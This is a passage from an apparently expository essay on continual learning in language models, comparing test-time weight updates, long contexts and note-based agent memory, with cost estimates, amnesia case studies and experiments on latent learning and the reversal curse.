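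The full method keeps attention, but only over the most recent 8,000 tokens. It updates the weights after every 1,000 tokens, so each chunk stays within the attention window until the weights have been updated on it. Only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change. In that quarter, Tandon and colleagues add a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The number of changing layers limits how much the model can learn from the text. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough to keep pace with full attention as the text grew longer, but updating one or three was not.

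The largest test used models with 3 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The new method had a lower loss than full attention at every length and kept its advantage as the context grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress the text into a running summary of fixed size, did worse relative to full attention as the context grew. The new method was also 2.7 times faster than full attention at 128,000 tokens. But most of its advantage in loss came from tokens early in the text, and the two were almost level near the end, so it did not learn much more from long texts than full attention did.

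Its updates do not last beyond the session either. The model starts each new text from the same weights, W(0), so if it read the history of the engineer's project on Monday, it would retain none of it in a new session on Tuesday. An operator could save the changed weights, but the training prepares W(0) for single texts of at most 128,000 tokens, not for months of accumulated changes. Tandon and colleagues present their work as continual learning, but by the definition of van de Ven and colleagues it is closer to test-time learning alone, because the model never has to keep what it learned from one text while learning from the next.

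Google's nested learning, published in November 2025, comes closer to lasting change. Its fast layers update immediately while its slow layers stay stable, so the slow layers could in principle carry something from one session to the next. According to the magazine Transformer, Google's test model HOPE, with 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. The tests showed better retention but did not cover whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that the method was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the method was enough.

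### Forgetting, separate weights and safety tests

Li and colleagues largely prevented forgetting by mixing old web pages, which they still had, into each update. A company that adapts someone else's model usually lacks the original training data, and one user's corrections amount to very little text. Adapters help by leaving the original weights unchanged. However, in a 2026 paper proposing a modular memory, Dorovatas and colleagues report that popular low-rank adapters can make forgetting worse over successive updates, and that merging several adapters remains difficult. They are more hopeful about training a model on its own attempts, which recent experiments found causes less forgetting than training it to imitate supplied answers.

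Separate weights for each user take up little space. Transformer compares the size of one low-rank adapter to a short iPhone video. The larger costs are likely to come from repeated training, which needs carefully adjusted settings for each update, and from replacing the underlying model. An adapter fits the model it was trained on, so the company may have to train it again for next year's model, whereas a text file of notes would still work. Engram also needs access to a model's weights, which rules out closed models unless their owners cooperate.

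A changing model is also hard to check. Developers now test a model, freeze its weights and release it, so people use the version that passed. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. If every user had a separate copy, one test would not cover them all. Users could also teach a model harmful behaviour on purpose. Liu adds that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Sutton acknowledges that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it and then freeze it, and he says Oak Lab's biggest ambition is a mind that keeps itself coherent while it learns.

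### What a weight update can lose

People who want a separate episodic memory also object that a weight update may not preserve when or how the model learned something. Solving forgetting would not answer this objection. The update rule uses the model's error in predicting the next token, so the date and the speaker affect the update only if the text mentions them. Suppose a model trained on the engineer's project advises against deleting the old file format. It might have learned this from the minutes of the March meeting, or it might have learned only a general caution about deleting things. The advice would be the same, but the model could have learned which customer the decision protected only if it had learned from the minutes.

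Tandon and colleagues accept some of this loss. They begin with the example of a person who has forgotten the first word of their first machine learning lecture but still benefits from what the lecture taught. Their method is meant to compress experience in the same way. In one test of how much detail it loses, they hid a pass-key in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of the text that fits in the attention window.

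| Length of text (tokens) | Share of text in the window | Window alone | Window plus weight updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128,000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The model's success rate closely follows the share of the text still in its window. It seems to find the pass-key when the key is in the window and hardly ever otherwise, so the weight updates added nothing measurable to its recall. The same updates did improve its predictions, so a model can learn from a text and still lose an arbitrary detail in it. The test does not measure whether the model remembers when or how it learned something, but a method that loses the pass-key is unlikely to keep the circumstances of a meeting that the text mentions once.

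Weights may still be able to hold an event despite the objection. Language models can give the dates and participants of many historical events, having learned them from repeated accounts in text. A company could write up each important meeting with its date, participants and reasons, and train a model on several versions of the account. That might work for events recognised as important at the time, but the March decision became important only in November.

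### A design that uses both kinds of learning

Dorovatas and colleagues, whose proposal came out of a Dagstuhl seminar on continual learning, think that neither weights nor context will be enough. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and models reason less well as contexts grow. Constantly updating the weights also takes a lot of computation, and it causes forgetting. Methods such as Titans move the changing weights into a separate module, but Dorovatas and colleagues think this only moves the forgetting there.

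They compare memories that keep items in separate entries with memories that spread items across a network's weights. For entries stored as raw data, such as text, the comparison looks like this:

| Property | Separate entries | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per item | Bulky | Compact |
| Total capacity | Grows with the number of items | Limited by the network |
| Adding an item | Fast | Fast or slow, depending on the method |
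| Interference between items | Low | High |
| Deleting one item | Easy | Difficult |
| Cost of finding an item | Grows with the number of items | Depends on the size of the network |
| Generalising to related cases | Limited | Strong |

The two kinds have complementary strengths, so the design uses both. A core model holds general knowledge and skills, a small working memory holds what is needed for the current task, and a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences beyond the session. While working, the system decides whether to consult the long-term memory, brings anything relevant into working memory, acts, and then decides what to store. It consolidates by replay only after enough experience has built up, to improve the core model's general skills rather than to make it memorise each entry.

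Pink and colleagues divide the engineer's job in much the same way, with single events in the store and gradual improvement in the weights. The weights would change rarely, which leaves fewer opportunities for forgetting, although any one update could still cause it. Dorovatas and colleagues offer a framework rather than a working system, and they leave open what to store and how to choose what to forget. The closest existing work they discuss combines retrieval with periodic fine-tuning, but its memory stays within single conversations, and its developers tested it on a fixed dataset rather than a changing stream.

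They also allow the system to compress or delete an experience once the core model has absorbed it, so the episodic objection applies again. If the system trained on the March meeting in June and then deleted the entry, the model might still handle old file formats cautiously in November but be unable to give the team's reason for keeping this one.

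## The case that long contexts, notes and new model versions are enough

The third view is that models need no new component. A model can read a long history in its context window and keep notes on whatever does not fit, and a better model can use those notes a few months later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known supporter of this view. In February 2026 he told Patel that training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as people do. He was not certain, but he expected the two to get a large part of the way there. He argued that training gives a model much broader knowledge than any one person has, so it has less to learn in a new job and can pick up the rest from its context. He pointed out that a million tokens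 of context would take him days or weeks to read, though he described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job.

Patel again gave the example of his editors. Amodei expected a model to learn Patel's taste by reading past interviews, the history of edits and reactions online, and by questioning Patel and his staff. He said people who use coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of the work. Amodei replied that this supports his view, because if reading the code gives a model what a new employee needs six months to learn, then the model got everything it needed through the context window. He is right about whatever the code contains, but in the software engineer's project, the code shows only that the program supports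 an old file format. It may not mention the customer who depends on that format.

Anthropic is working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but he argues that most of the economic effect does not depend on one. In a July 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he imagined ten million Nobel laureates who could never absorb a new textbook, and said they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. That is probably true, but a system could be that useful and still lack part of general intelligence.

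### The cost of holding a long history

Amodei also told Kantrowitz that nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and its hardware, estimates that a smaller window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of experience at 30,000 tokens a day. He thinks this is more than enough to become competent at a new job, if the work is mostly text and models can use such a long context.

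The cost comes mainly from the cache of keys and values, which every layer of the model keeps for every token. Suppose a model has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128, and uses 2 bytes for each number. One token then takes:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 328 kB per token, or about 4.9 TB for Nesov's 15 million tokens. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has about 14 TB of fast memory, so one worker's history would fill a third of it. Amodei's 100 million words would need about 44 TB. Stored as plain text, the 15 million tokens would take up only about 60 MB.

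A comment under the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives figures for a rough cost estimate. A newer Nvidia chip costs about $3.40 an hour and reads 8 TB a second from its memory, and three and a half of them hold 1 TB. The 4.9 TB cache would occupy about 17 chips and cost about $58 an hour, which is closer to an engineer's pay than to a chatbot subscription. This excludes the cost of running the model itself. With ordinary attention, the model reads the whole cache for every token it writes, so it could write at most about 28 tokens a second.

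Several methods reduce the storage. The example already uses one, in which several attention heads share each set of keys and values, as is usual in large models. If each of the 64 heads had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large. The table shows how much two further changes would save.

| Change | Storage for 15 million tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 TB |
| 1 byte a number | 2.5 TB |
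| Half a byte a number | 1.2 TB |
| Full history in 20 layers, only recent text in the other 60 | 1.2 TB |
| 1 byte a number, and full history in 20 layers | 0.6 TB |

Some models also compress each token's keys and values into one shorter vector. In sparse attention, the model reads only the parts of the cache that look relevant, which speeds up text generation but saves no storage. An operator can move the cache to cheaper memory between sessions. The chips for a 0.6 TB cache would cost about $7 an hour. These changes may reduce accuracy, but they make a history of this size affordable for well-paid work.

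The estimate of 30,000 tokens a day is harder to defend, because it is roughly what a person might read or think, and agents process text much faster. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, has an agent compare eight synthetic review articles on animals and yeast in ageing research. The task took 335,000 tokens, almost all of them the text of the articles. A window of 15 million tokens would hold about 45 such tasks, which is less than a week's work at ten a day. An agent's complete history will therefore outgrow even a very long window, and the system will have to choose what to keep.

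### Accuracy in long contexts

Patel objected that context windows had hardly grown in two years and that models get worse at using long ones. The first point is now out of date, since GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens and Isabella He gives 1 million for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. But the second still holds. She reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, which developers call context rot. Anthropic's *Context editing* also says that irrelevant content "degrades model focus".

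How much accuracy falls depends on the task. In the pass-key test by Tandon and colleagues, the model with full attention almost always found the key, even in the longest texts. But a pass-key is about the easiest thing to find, because the question names it and one passage contains the answer. A model that has to decide whether to delete old code isn't told to look for the meeting where the matter was settled, so its recall could be much worse at work than on the pass-key test.

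Amodei attributes much of the decline to developers training models on short contexts and then offering them to customers with longer ones. He thinks developers can fix this by training at the full length, and he calls long context "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem. Patel pointed out that the same amount of computation would cover fewer training examples if each were longer. Suitable examples are also scarce, because few texts run to millions of tokens and contain an early remark that determines the correct response at the end. Developers would therefore have to construct many of the tasks themselves.

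Supporters of long contexts also argue that learning a job does not require exact recall. Someone who read a textbook a year ago has forgotten the wording but may still have the skills, and a model might need only the skills too. This is a good argument about the engineer's growing speed at repairs, but it doesn't apply to recalling the March decision, which requires the forgotten detail.

### How deployed systems keep notes

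Most deployed agents keep their contexts fairly short and store the rest as text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup in which the developer provides a folder and the model can create, read, edit or delete files in it through tool calls. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the folder before doing anything else, and to record its progress because its context might be reset at any time. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session read both at the start and update the log before it ends.

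Claude Code loads two sets of notes at the start of every session, according to Anthropic. The user writes one, and the model writes the other from the user's corrections and preferences. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kB (about 6,000 tokens) of the model's notes. Anthropic advises users to keep their own notes under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either.

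When a session's context fills up, the harness can have a model summarise it and continue from the summary. Isabella He tried this with the agent that read eight articles. A summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the articles and everything the agent had done so far. She checked the summary for six details. It included all three facts central to the comparison, such as the shortest-lived vertebrate in ageing research, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The agent ran two searches and wrote its comparison without reopening any article. This was a single demonstration, and she picked the three figures because she expected the summary to omit them. A developer can tell the model what to preserve only if they know in advance what will matter.

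A method that takes less compute clears old search results and file contents from the context but keeps a record that the agent looked at them. The agent can open a file again if necessary, so nothing is lost as long as the original still exists. This doesn't work for a conversation that nobody saved.

An agent can find a stored note by opening a file by name, searching for particular words, or using software that represents each passage as a list of numbers and returns the passages closest to the query. Another comment under *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context window. The model writes small programs to search the text and calls copies of itself to read parts of it. In the paper the comment discusses, this method did better than ordinary reading, even on texts that would have fit in the window. With GPT-5, the median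 cost was about the same, but the runs took several times as long.

Some systems also merge notes between sessions, which both Anthropic and OpenAI call "dreaming". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reads past sessions and existing notes, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the notes. Developers can approve the changes first. The process has the same purpose as consolidation, but it produces text and leaves the weights unchanged. Like consolidation, it may drop a decision that a team made only once.

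ChatGPT's memory has changed in a similar way. In 2024 it saved items during a conversation, mostly when the user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated. Since April 2025 a background process has drawn on past chats as well, and the version released in June 2026 maintains a summary that the user can read and correct. After a trip, for example, it should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which preserves the event and its date. However, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, and recommends the older saved memories for anything it must always remember.

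### Whether notes improve later work

OpenAI tested the 2026 version against the 2025 version, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results. Factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy over time, which covers cases like the Singapore trip, rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. These are large gains, although the 2026 version still failed about a quarter of the tests of accuracy over time. All three scores measure whether ChatGPT uses what it knows about someone, so an assistant could do well on them without getting any better at a job.

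Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, reports something closer to learning on the job. Its agents began to carry notes between sessions on awkward file types and how particular tools behave, and Anthropic says that completion rates in Harvey's tests rose about sixfold. Anthropic's product announcement doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks. A rate can only rise sixfold if it starts below about 17 per cent, so the agents must have failed at most of these tasks before they had notes. A few notes about recurring obstacles could produce such a jump, but they might add little for an agent that already succeeds most of the time.

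The Twenty Questions experiment by Wang and colleagues is better controlled, and it found gains of only 4 to 6 per cent from self-written strategies. Its models date from 2024, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a reason to expect larger gains from newer ones. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish information in its context from information in its weights, then predict how a fresh copy of itself will respond to the note. It also has to recognise when an old note is irrelevant. According to the essay, one recent model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation.

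The essay proposes training these skills directly. After finishing a task, the model writes notes, and a fresh copy then attempts further tasks with them. Most of these tasks resemble the first, a few are identical to it, and about a tenth are quite different, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes. The model is rewarded for its performance across the tasks and penalized for the length of its notes. The scheme is plausible because developers already train models by reward, but the essay presents it as an untested sketch.

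### Leaving the notes to a newer model

The essay also estimates how long notes alone could last. Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, which leaves 500,000 tokens for notes that always stay in context. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the space fills up in 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which compresses the notes and continues from them. More detailed documentation stays on disk, and the model opens it when necessary.

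According to the essay, these numbers are made up. A model that wrote only 1,000 tokens a day would have room for 500 days. At the original rate of 10,000 tokens a day, a new model that cut the notes by half would free 250,000 tokens, enough for only 25 more days. To last another 50 days, it would also need a window 250,000 tokens longer. Deployed systems load far fewer notes. Claude Code loads about 6,000 tokens of its own notes, a limit that a model writing 10,000 tokens a day would reach before the end of the first day.

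New model versions improve general ability. The essay argues that a job requires both information about the particular workplace, which notes can hold, and intelligence, which comes with the next model. It also argues that replacing the model every hour instead of every 50 days would be indistinguishable from continual learning.

That last step goes too far, because the company's notes are not part of the new model's training. The model may be better at programming in general without having learned anything in its weights about this project, and shortening the interval between versions would not change that. The developer could train each model on the company's records, but that would mean relying partly on learning in the weights, and many companies would refuse to hand the records over. One commenter works around this by publishing documentation on the open web, where later models may pick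 it up in training. A model from early 2026 knew some of this writing, but not the parts published after its training data ended in May 2025. This is a form of learning across versions, but it is slow and only suits people who are willing to make their information public.

### Missing notes and unwritten skill

Notes leave out whatever nobody thought to record, which could include the reason for the March decision. Supporters can reply that text costs so little to store that the system could keep transcripts of every meeting and message and select what it needs later. This is a good reply when a transcript exists, but it fails if two people settled the matter in a corridor. A human colleague who was not there would be no better off, though.

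Even if everything is on file, the agent still has to realise that there is something to look up. A person in the engineer's position often remembers the meeting without trying, because the proposal to delete the old code reminds them of it. A developer could require the agent to search past decisions before it deletes anything, which would probably catch this case, but each such rule covers only a situation that somebody foresaw. Routine tidying could also remove the note from March, because Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time, and by November the note could easily be one of them.

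Skill is a harder problem, because people often can't put into words what they do well. In the discussion under *Prosaic Continual Learning*, one commenter says that models can learn the rules of chess from their context but cannot learn to play like the best human players from a similar amount of experience. They also expect trouble with new specialised theories, which a researcher has to become fluent in and not just look up. Another participant describes teaching Claude the rules of an invented game. Claude could play, with mistakes, and the participant predicts that notes on those mistakes would make the next copy play better. Neither gives measurements, but both may be right, since improving a little at a new game takes much less skill than mastering chess.

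Another reply is that people depend on trained intuition only because they can hold so few things in mind. A model that can keep a million tokens in context, and reads thousands of times faster than a person, might look things up in its notes where a human expert would rely on habit. That could work for a job made up of many facts and conventions. The argument is less convincing for chess, where weaker players also know the rules and good players differ from them in what they notice on the board.

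Another suggestion in the discussion is to replace written notes with a large, fixed-size store of numbers for each user, while leaving the main weights unchanged. The model would update this store as it works, much as test-time training updates a small network. One commenter estimates that reading 85 GB of such a store for every token would cost about $10 per million tokens, and that 85 GB should be more than enough to encode a skill like chess. The commenter adds that nobody yet has a method for learning difficult new skills through such a store, and that existing models mostly use their context to look things up.

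## Do memory for events and gradual learning come apart?

People who want AI to have a separate episodic memory treat remembering events and learning gradually as two abilities, while people who want AI to learn in its weights tend to treat them as one. If they are two abilities, some learners should have one without the other. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied patients who come close to having only one, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks with a similar split.

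### Skills without memory of the practice

The best-known patient is H.M. (1926–2008). In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including part of the hippocampus, to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards, he could not form new memories of his life and had lost some from before the operation (Squire and Wixted, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.*, 2011). His IQ stayed above the average of 100, at 116 when he was 44 and 112 when he was 71–72 (*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*).

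H.M.'s working memory survived too. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but when something distracted him he forgot the whole episode. He could repeat six digits at the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same seven 25 times. Healthy people allowed the same number of repetitions eventually managed strings as long as 20 digits.

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while seeing it and his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried the task before. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) found that he kept the skill for a year. The patients in the study also transferred it to a new pattern as well as healthy people did, so they had learned more than a particular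 sequence of movements.

Amnesic patients can learn more than motor skills, which researchers had thought for some years might be a special case. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had amnesic patients practise reading words printed in mirror image. The patients improved at a normal rate but remembered the sessions and the words poorly. Cohen and Squire used this result to distinguish declarative from procedural memory.

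The result also holds in larger groups. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues compared 28 amnesic patients with 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, a task in which people follow a moving target by hand, and all 28 patients learned it normally. One of them, known as Boswell, had one of the most severe impairments ever reported in learning facts and events. Some amnesic patients have also learned skills required for office jobs. Glisky and Schacter (1988), in *Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders*, found that patients with several kinds of brain damage could learn to operate a computer.

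*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that H.M. did not trace the star by skill alone, because the experimenters told him what to do at every session and he used those instructions. This is a good objection to a sharp division between skill and factual knowledge, but it does not explain his improvement, since he would have needed the instructions just as much on the first day as on the third. He kept the skill from one day to the next, but had no memory of acquiring it.

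Amnesic patients can also gradually learn some things that other people memorise. Squire and Wixted describe a task in which participants learn which object in each of eight pairs is correct. Healthy people needed fewer than 80 trials. Profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000, but they eventually chose correctly over 90 per cent of the time. When the experimenters changed the format of the task, however, the patients could not apply what they had learned, and their performance collapsed.

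### Facts without events

*Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (1997), by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, describes three young people who had severe amnesia for everyday events but still acquired general knowledge. One had suffered brain injury at birth, one by the age of 4 and one at 9, and brain scans showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides in all three. They all attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. These cases do not fit the idea that general knowledge is what remains of many separate events, which predicts that someone who cannot retain events will end up knowing very little.

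This condition is called developmental amnesia. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews studies of it, including one of 18 patients whose hippocampi were 28 to 62 per cent smaller than normal. Their mean IQ was 95, but they scored 61 on a memory scale that also has an average of about 100. Matched healthy people scored 108 on the memory scale.

A patient called Jon illustrates the difference. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* reports that he has an IQ of 114 and hippocampi about half the normal size. He often visits the researchers' laboratory, and normally takes a lift up from the underground station. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived he said he had taken the lift, and when the researchers asked how he knew, he said he always took it. Jon knew how he usually made the journey but did not remember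 the one exception. If the software engineer's team usually dropped old file formats but made an exception for this one, a model that had learned only the project's habits could make the same mistake about the March meeting.

Jon learns new facts more slowly than other people but forgets fewer of them. In one experiment, healthy participants could reliably recall a set of new facts after three rounds of study, while Jon recalled only half of his after six. Twelve weeks later the gap was much smaller. Jon recalled 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and 33 per cent from the second, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the healthy participants. The gap narrowed because the healthy participants had forgotten more. They may at first have relied partly on memories of the study sessions, which then faded.

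How the patients practise also matters. Three patients, including Jon, studied written texts and answered recall questions after each reading. They could recall about 35 per cent of the material by the third reading and did no better after the sixth. When four patients instead watched videos based on the same texts and practised with multiple-choice questions, they later answered 85 per cent of the questions without seeing the choices. But they struggled when the researchers asked them to report whatever they remembered, because they had kept much of the information but needed specific questions to recall it.

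### The dispute about facts

People who become amnesic as adults do much worse than Jon at learning facts. Elward and Vargha-Khadem contrast him with P.S., who suffered hippocampal damage at 40. She kept her old vocabulary and general knowledge, but she had trouble with words that had entered the language and people who had become famous since her injury.

*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) collects stronger examples. In one study, H.M. tried to learn the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people needed about seven trials. H.M. had learned none of the words after 20 trials, when the experimenters stopped, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. In another study, amnesic patients learned 40 three-word sentences and then had to supply the missing last word. They went from 0 to 19 per cent correct, compared with more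 than 75 per cent for healthy people. One patient, E.P., who had no detectable memory for events, learned none of the sentences.

Later research found that amnesic patients can learn some facts under favourable conditions. H.M. eventually recognised some people who had become famous after his operation, though he knew little about them. Teaching methods that prevent wrong guesses helped other patients learn computer terms. Duff and colleagues argue that psychologists first asked whether learning facts depends on the hippocampus as much as remembering events does, but that this research gradually led them to ask whether amnesic patients can learn any facts at all. Patients can learn some, but one who needs 48 trials instead of 4 to learn a few facts is still severely impaired. Duff and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus is necessary for both learning facts and remembering events.

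Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) defended the opposite view, that the hippocampus is needed to remember events but not necessarily facts. Age at injury may explain some of the conflict, because a child's brain can reorganise more than an adult's. But Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin found the split between memory for events and memory for facts in 11 patients regardless of age at injury, which ranged from around birth through childhood. The dispute therefore mostly concerns adults, and few adults have damage confined to the hippocampus.

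### What the patients can prove

A patient may fail one task and pass another just because the first is harder, not because they have lost a separate system. One damaged system might still be enough for star tracing but not for remembering a conversation. Psychologists therefore look for other patients with the opposite pattern, because a difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. They have found such patients for habit learning. Many people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts a different part of the brain, remember the training sessions but have trouble learning tasks in which an answer is only probably right. Amnesic patients learn such tasks at a normal rate.

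The evidence about anatomy is weaker. H.M.'s surgeon also destroyed nearly all of the amygdala, a neighbouring structure, and left roughly the rear half of the hippocampus in place. Nobody ever established whether that half still worked. A patient called R.B. had damage limited to one part of the hippocampus, and his amnesia was much milder than H.M.'s. Tulving studied K.C., who after a motorcycle accident could not recall any event from his life but kept much of his general knowledge. His damage extended well beyond the hippocampus, so his case is stronger evidence about the two kinds of memory than about where the brain stores them.

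Another complication is that Jon's remaining hippocampal tissue might have helped him learn facts. He can remember experiencing a few events, and in a brain scanner his hippocampus was more active for these than for events he only knew had happened. His case shows that a child can acquire normal knowledge with very poor memory for events, but not that a child could do so without any memory for events.

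The patients show that people can improve at a skill without remembering the practice. The evidence on facts is mixed. Children whose brain damage leaves them with little memory for events can still learn a great deal as they grow up, but they learn each new fact slowly, and adults who suffer similar damage learn hardly any.

### Latent learning and the reversal curse

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network with and without access to its past experience, to find out what such access adds. Researchers cannot run this comparison in people, because they cannot remove a person's hippocampus between experiments. McClelland is a co-author, so the work extends complementary learning systems theory and is not an independent check on it.

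The name comes from experiments on rats, which Hugh Blodgett began in the 1920s and Edward Tolman developed. A rat that was neither hungry nor thirsty would explore a maze and ignore the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put it back hungry, it ran straight to the food. It had learned where the food was before it needed any. Damage to the hippocampus abolished this ability in some experiments but not in others.

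Lampinen and colleagues define the corresponding problem for a network in terms of a text and a task. Let x be the material the network reads, t a cue that says what to do with it, and f(x, t) the correct response. Training then consists of sequences of the form:

[x, t, f(x, t)]

In their example, x is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", t is the question "Who did Plato teach?" and the response is "Aristotle". A different task, t′, is "Who taught Aristotle?", which the network has learned to perform on other material. The answer is latent in the training data, meaning that it follows from x but no training sequence has required it. Let x′ be a context without the sentence. Lampinen and colleagues predict that the network will generally fail to produce f(x, t′) when given only x′ and t′, even though it does well with the other three combinations of context and task.

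| Question | Is the sentence in the context window? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct, from training |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

The last failure is called the reversal curse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described language models that could learn that X is Y's son but could not then say that Y is X's parent. An earlier 2025 study by Lampinen and others compared fine-tuning with in-context learning. Models that failed to reverse a statement after training on it could easily reverse it when it was in the prompt.

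A small memory shows how this can happen. Represent Plato by the pair (1, 0) and Aristotle by (0, 1), and use a memory with four weights, two for each number it returns. Training it to return Aristotle when given Plato, with the same rule as for the two-weight memory earlier, leaves these weights:

- first number returned: 0 × first input + 0 × second input
- second number returned: 1 × first input + 0 × second input

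Given Plato, (1, 0), the memory returns (0, 1), which is Aristotle. Given Aristotle, (0, 1), it returns (0, 0), or nothing. Someone who inspected the weights could work out that Plato goes with Aristotle, but the memory can only retrieve Aristotle from Plato, not the reverse. A transformer is far more complicated and does generalise to reversals in some conditions, but its training creates a similar bias. Learning to predict the sentence makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but nothing in that step makes "Plato" more likely as the answer to a question about Aristotle.

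### Training alone and training with retrieval

Lampinen and colleagues tested the prediction in four settings. They trained the networks from scratch, mostly on invented material, so no network could have learned the answers beforehand. For the text tasks they generally used a transformer with 12 layers, which is very small by current standards.

The experimenters compared an ordinary network with one that could retrieve past experiences. They used "oracle" retrieval, meaning that they knew which earlier document or episode contained the relevant information and put it into the network's context themselves. In most tasks they mixed it with randomly chosen irrelevant ones, for a total of three to seven. They did this during both training and the final test. The network never had to predict the retrieved text, so both versions trained on the same number of tokens.

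The first setting used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents gave a codebook's definition, some gave a message and its encoded version, and some gave both. For certain codebooks, the experimenters left some symbols out of every message, so the network saw their translations only in the definitions. In the final test, it had to encode messages made only of those symbols, with the codebook's name but not its definition in context. The ordinary network could recite the definition, and could encode the symbols when the definition was in context, but it scored close to zero on the final test. The network with retrieval did very well on it.

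The second setting was a simple test of reversal, with 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations. For example, "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The training data included all 20,000 statements in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse, leaving 200 reversals for the test. Despite the many examples of reversal in training, the ordinary network scored near zero on these 200, and retrieval again largely solved the problem.

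In the third, the networks read 11,000 short documents about a hierarchy of 1,100 entities and their properties. The questions required rewording, reversals, two-step deductions, or inferences about a category from its parent category alone, and each had 64 possible answers. The ordinary network sometimes did fairly well. If all the other birds in the material have wings, a network can guess that eagles do too without retrieving anything. When the experimenters chose wrong answers that were as closely associated with the subject as the right one, both networks did worse and the benefit of retrieval became clearer, though it was still small.

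The last setting was closest to the rat experiments. An agent had to find a named object in a maze of small rooms while seeing only a five-by-five grid of squares around it. Each maze held 20 objects. During training the agent had to go to 15 of them, but it often passed the other five, which became the goals in the test. One version of the agent learned by reinforcement from images, in 3,072 mazes. The other learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. In both versions, agents with retrieval reached the new goals significantly more often than agents without it. They still did much worse on these than on the goals from training, perhaps because planning a long route from remembered episodes is harder than looking up one fact.

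| Setting | What the test required | Training alone | Training with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Using translations seen only in definitions | Near zero | Very good |
| Simple reversals | 200 statements never seen in reverse | Near zero | Very good |
| Hierarchy of entities | Inferences from facts in other documents | Fairly good with strong associations, worse without | Somewhat better, mainly without strong associations |
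| Mazes | Reaching objects that were never goals | Low, with some success by exploring | Significantly better, but far from perfect |

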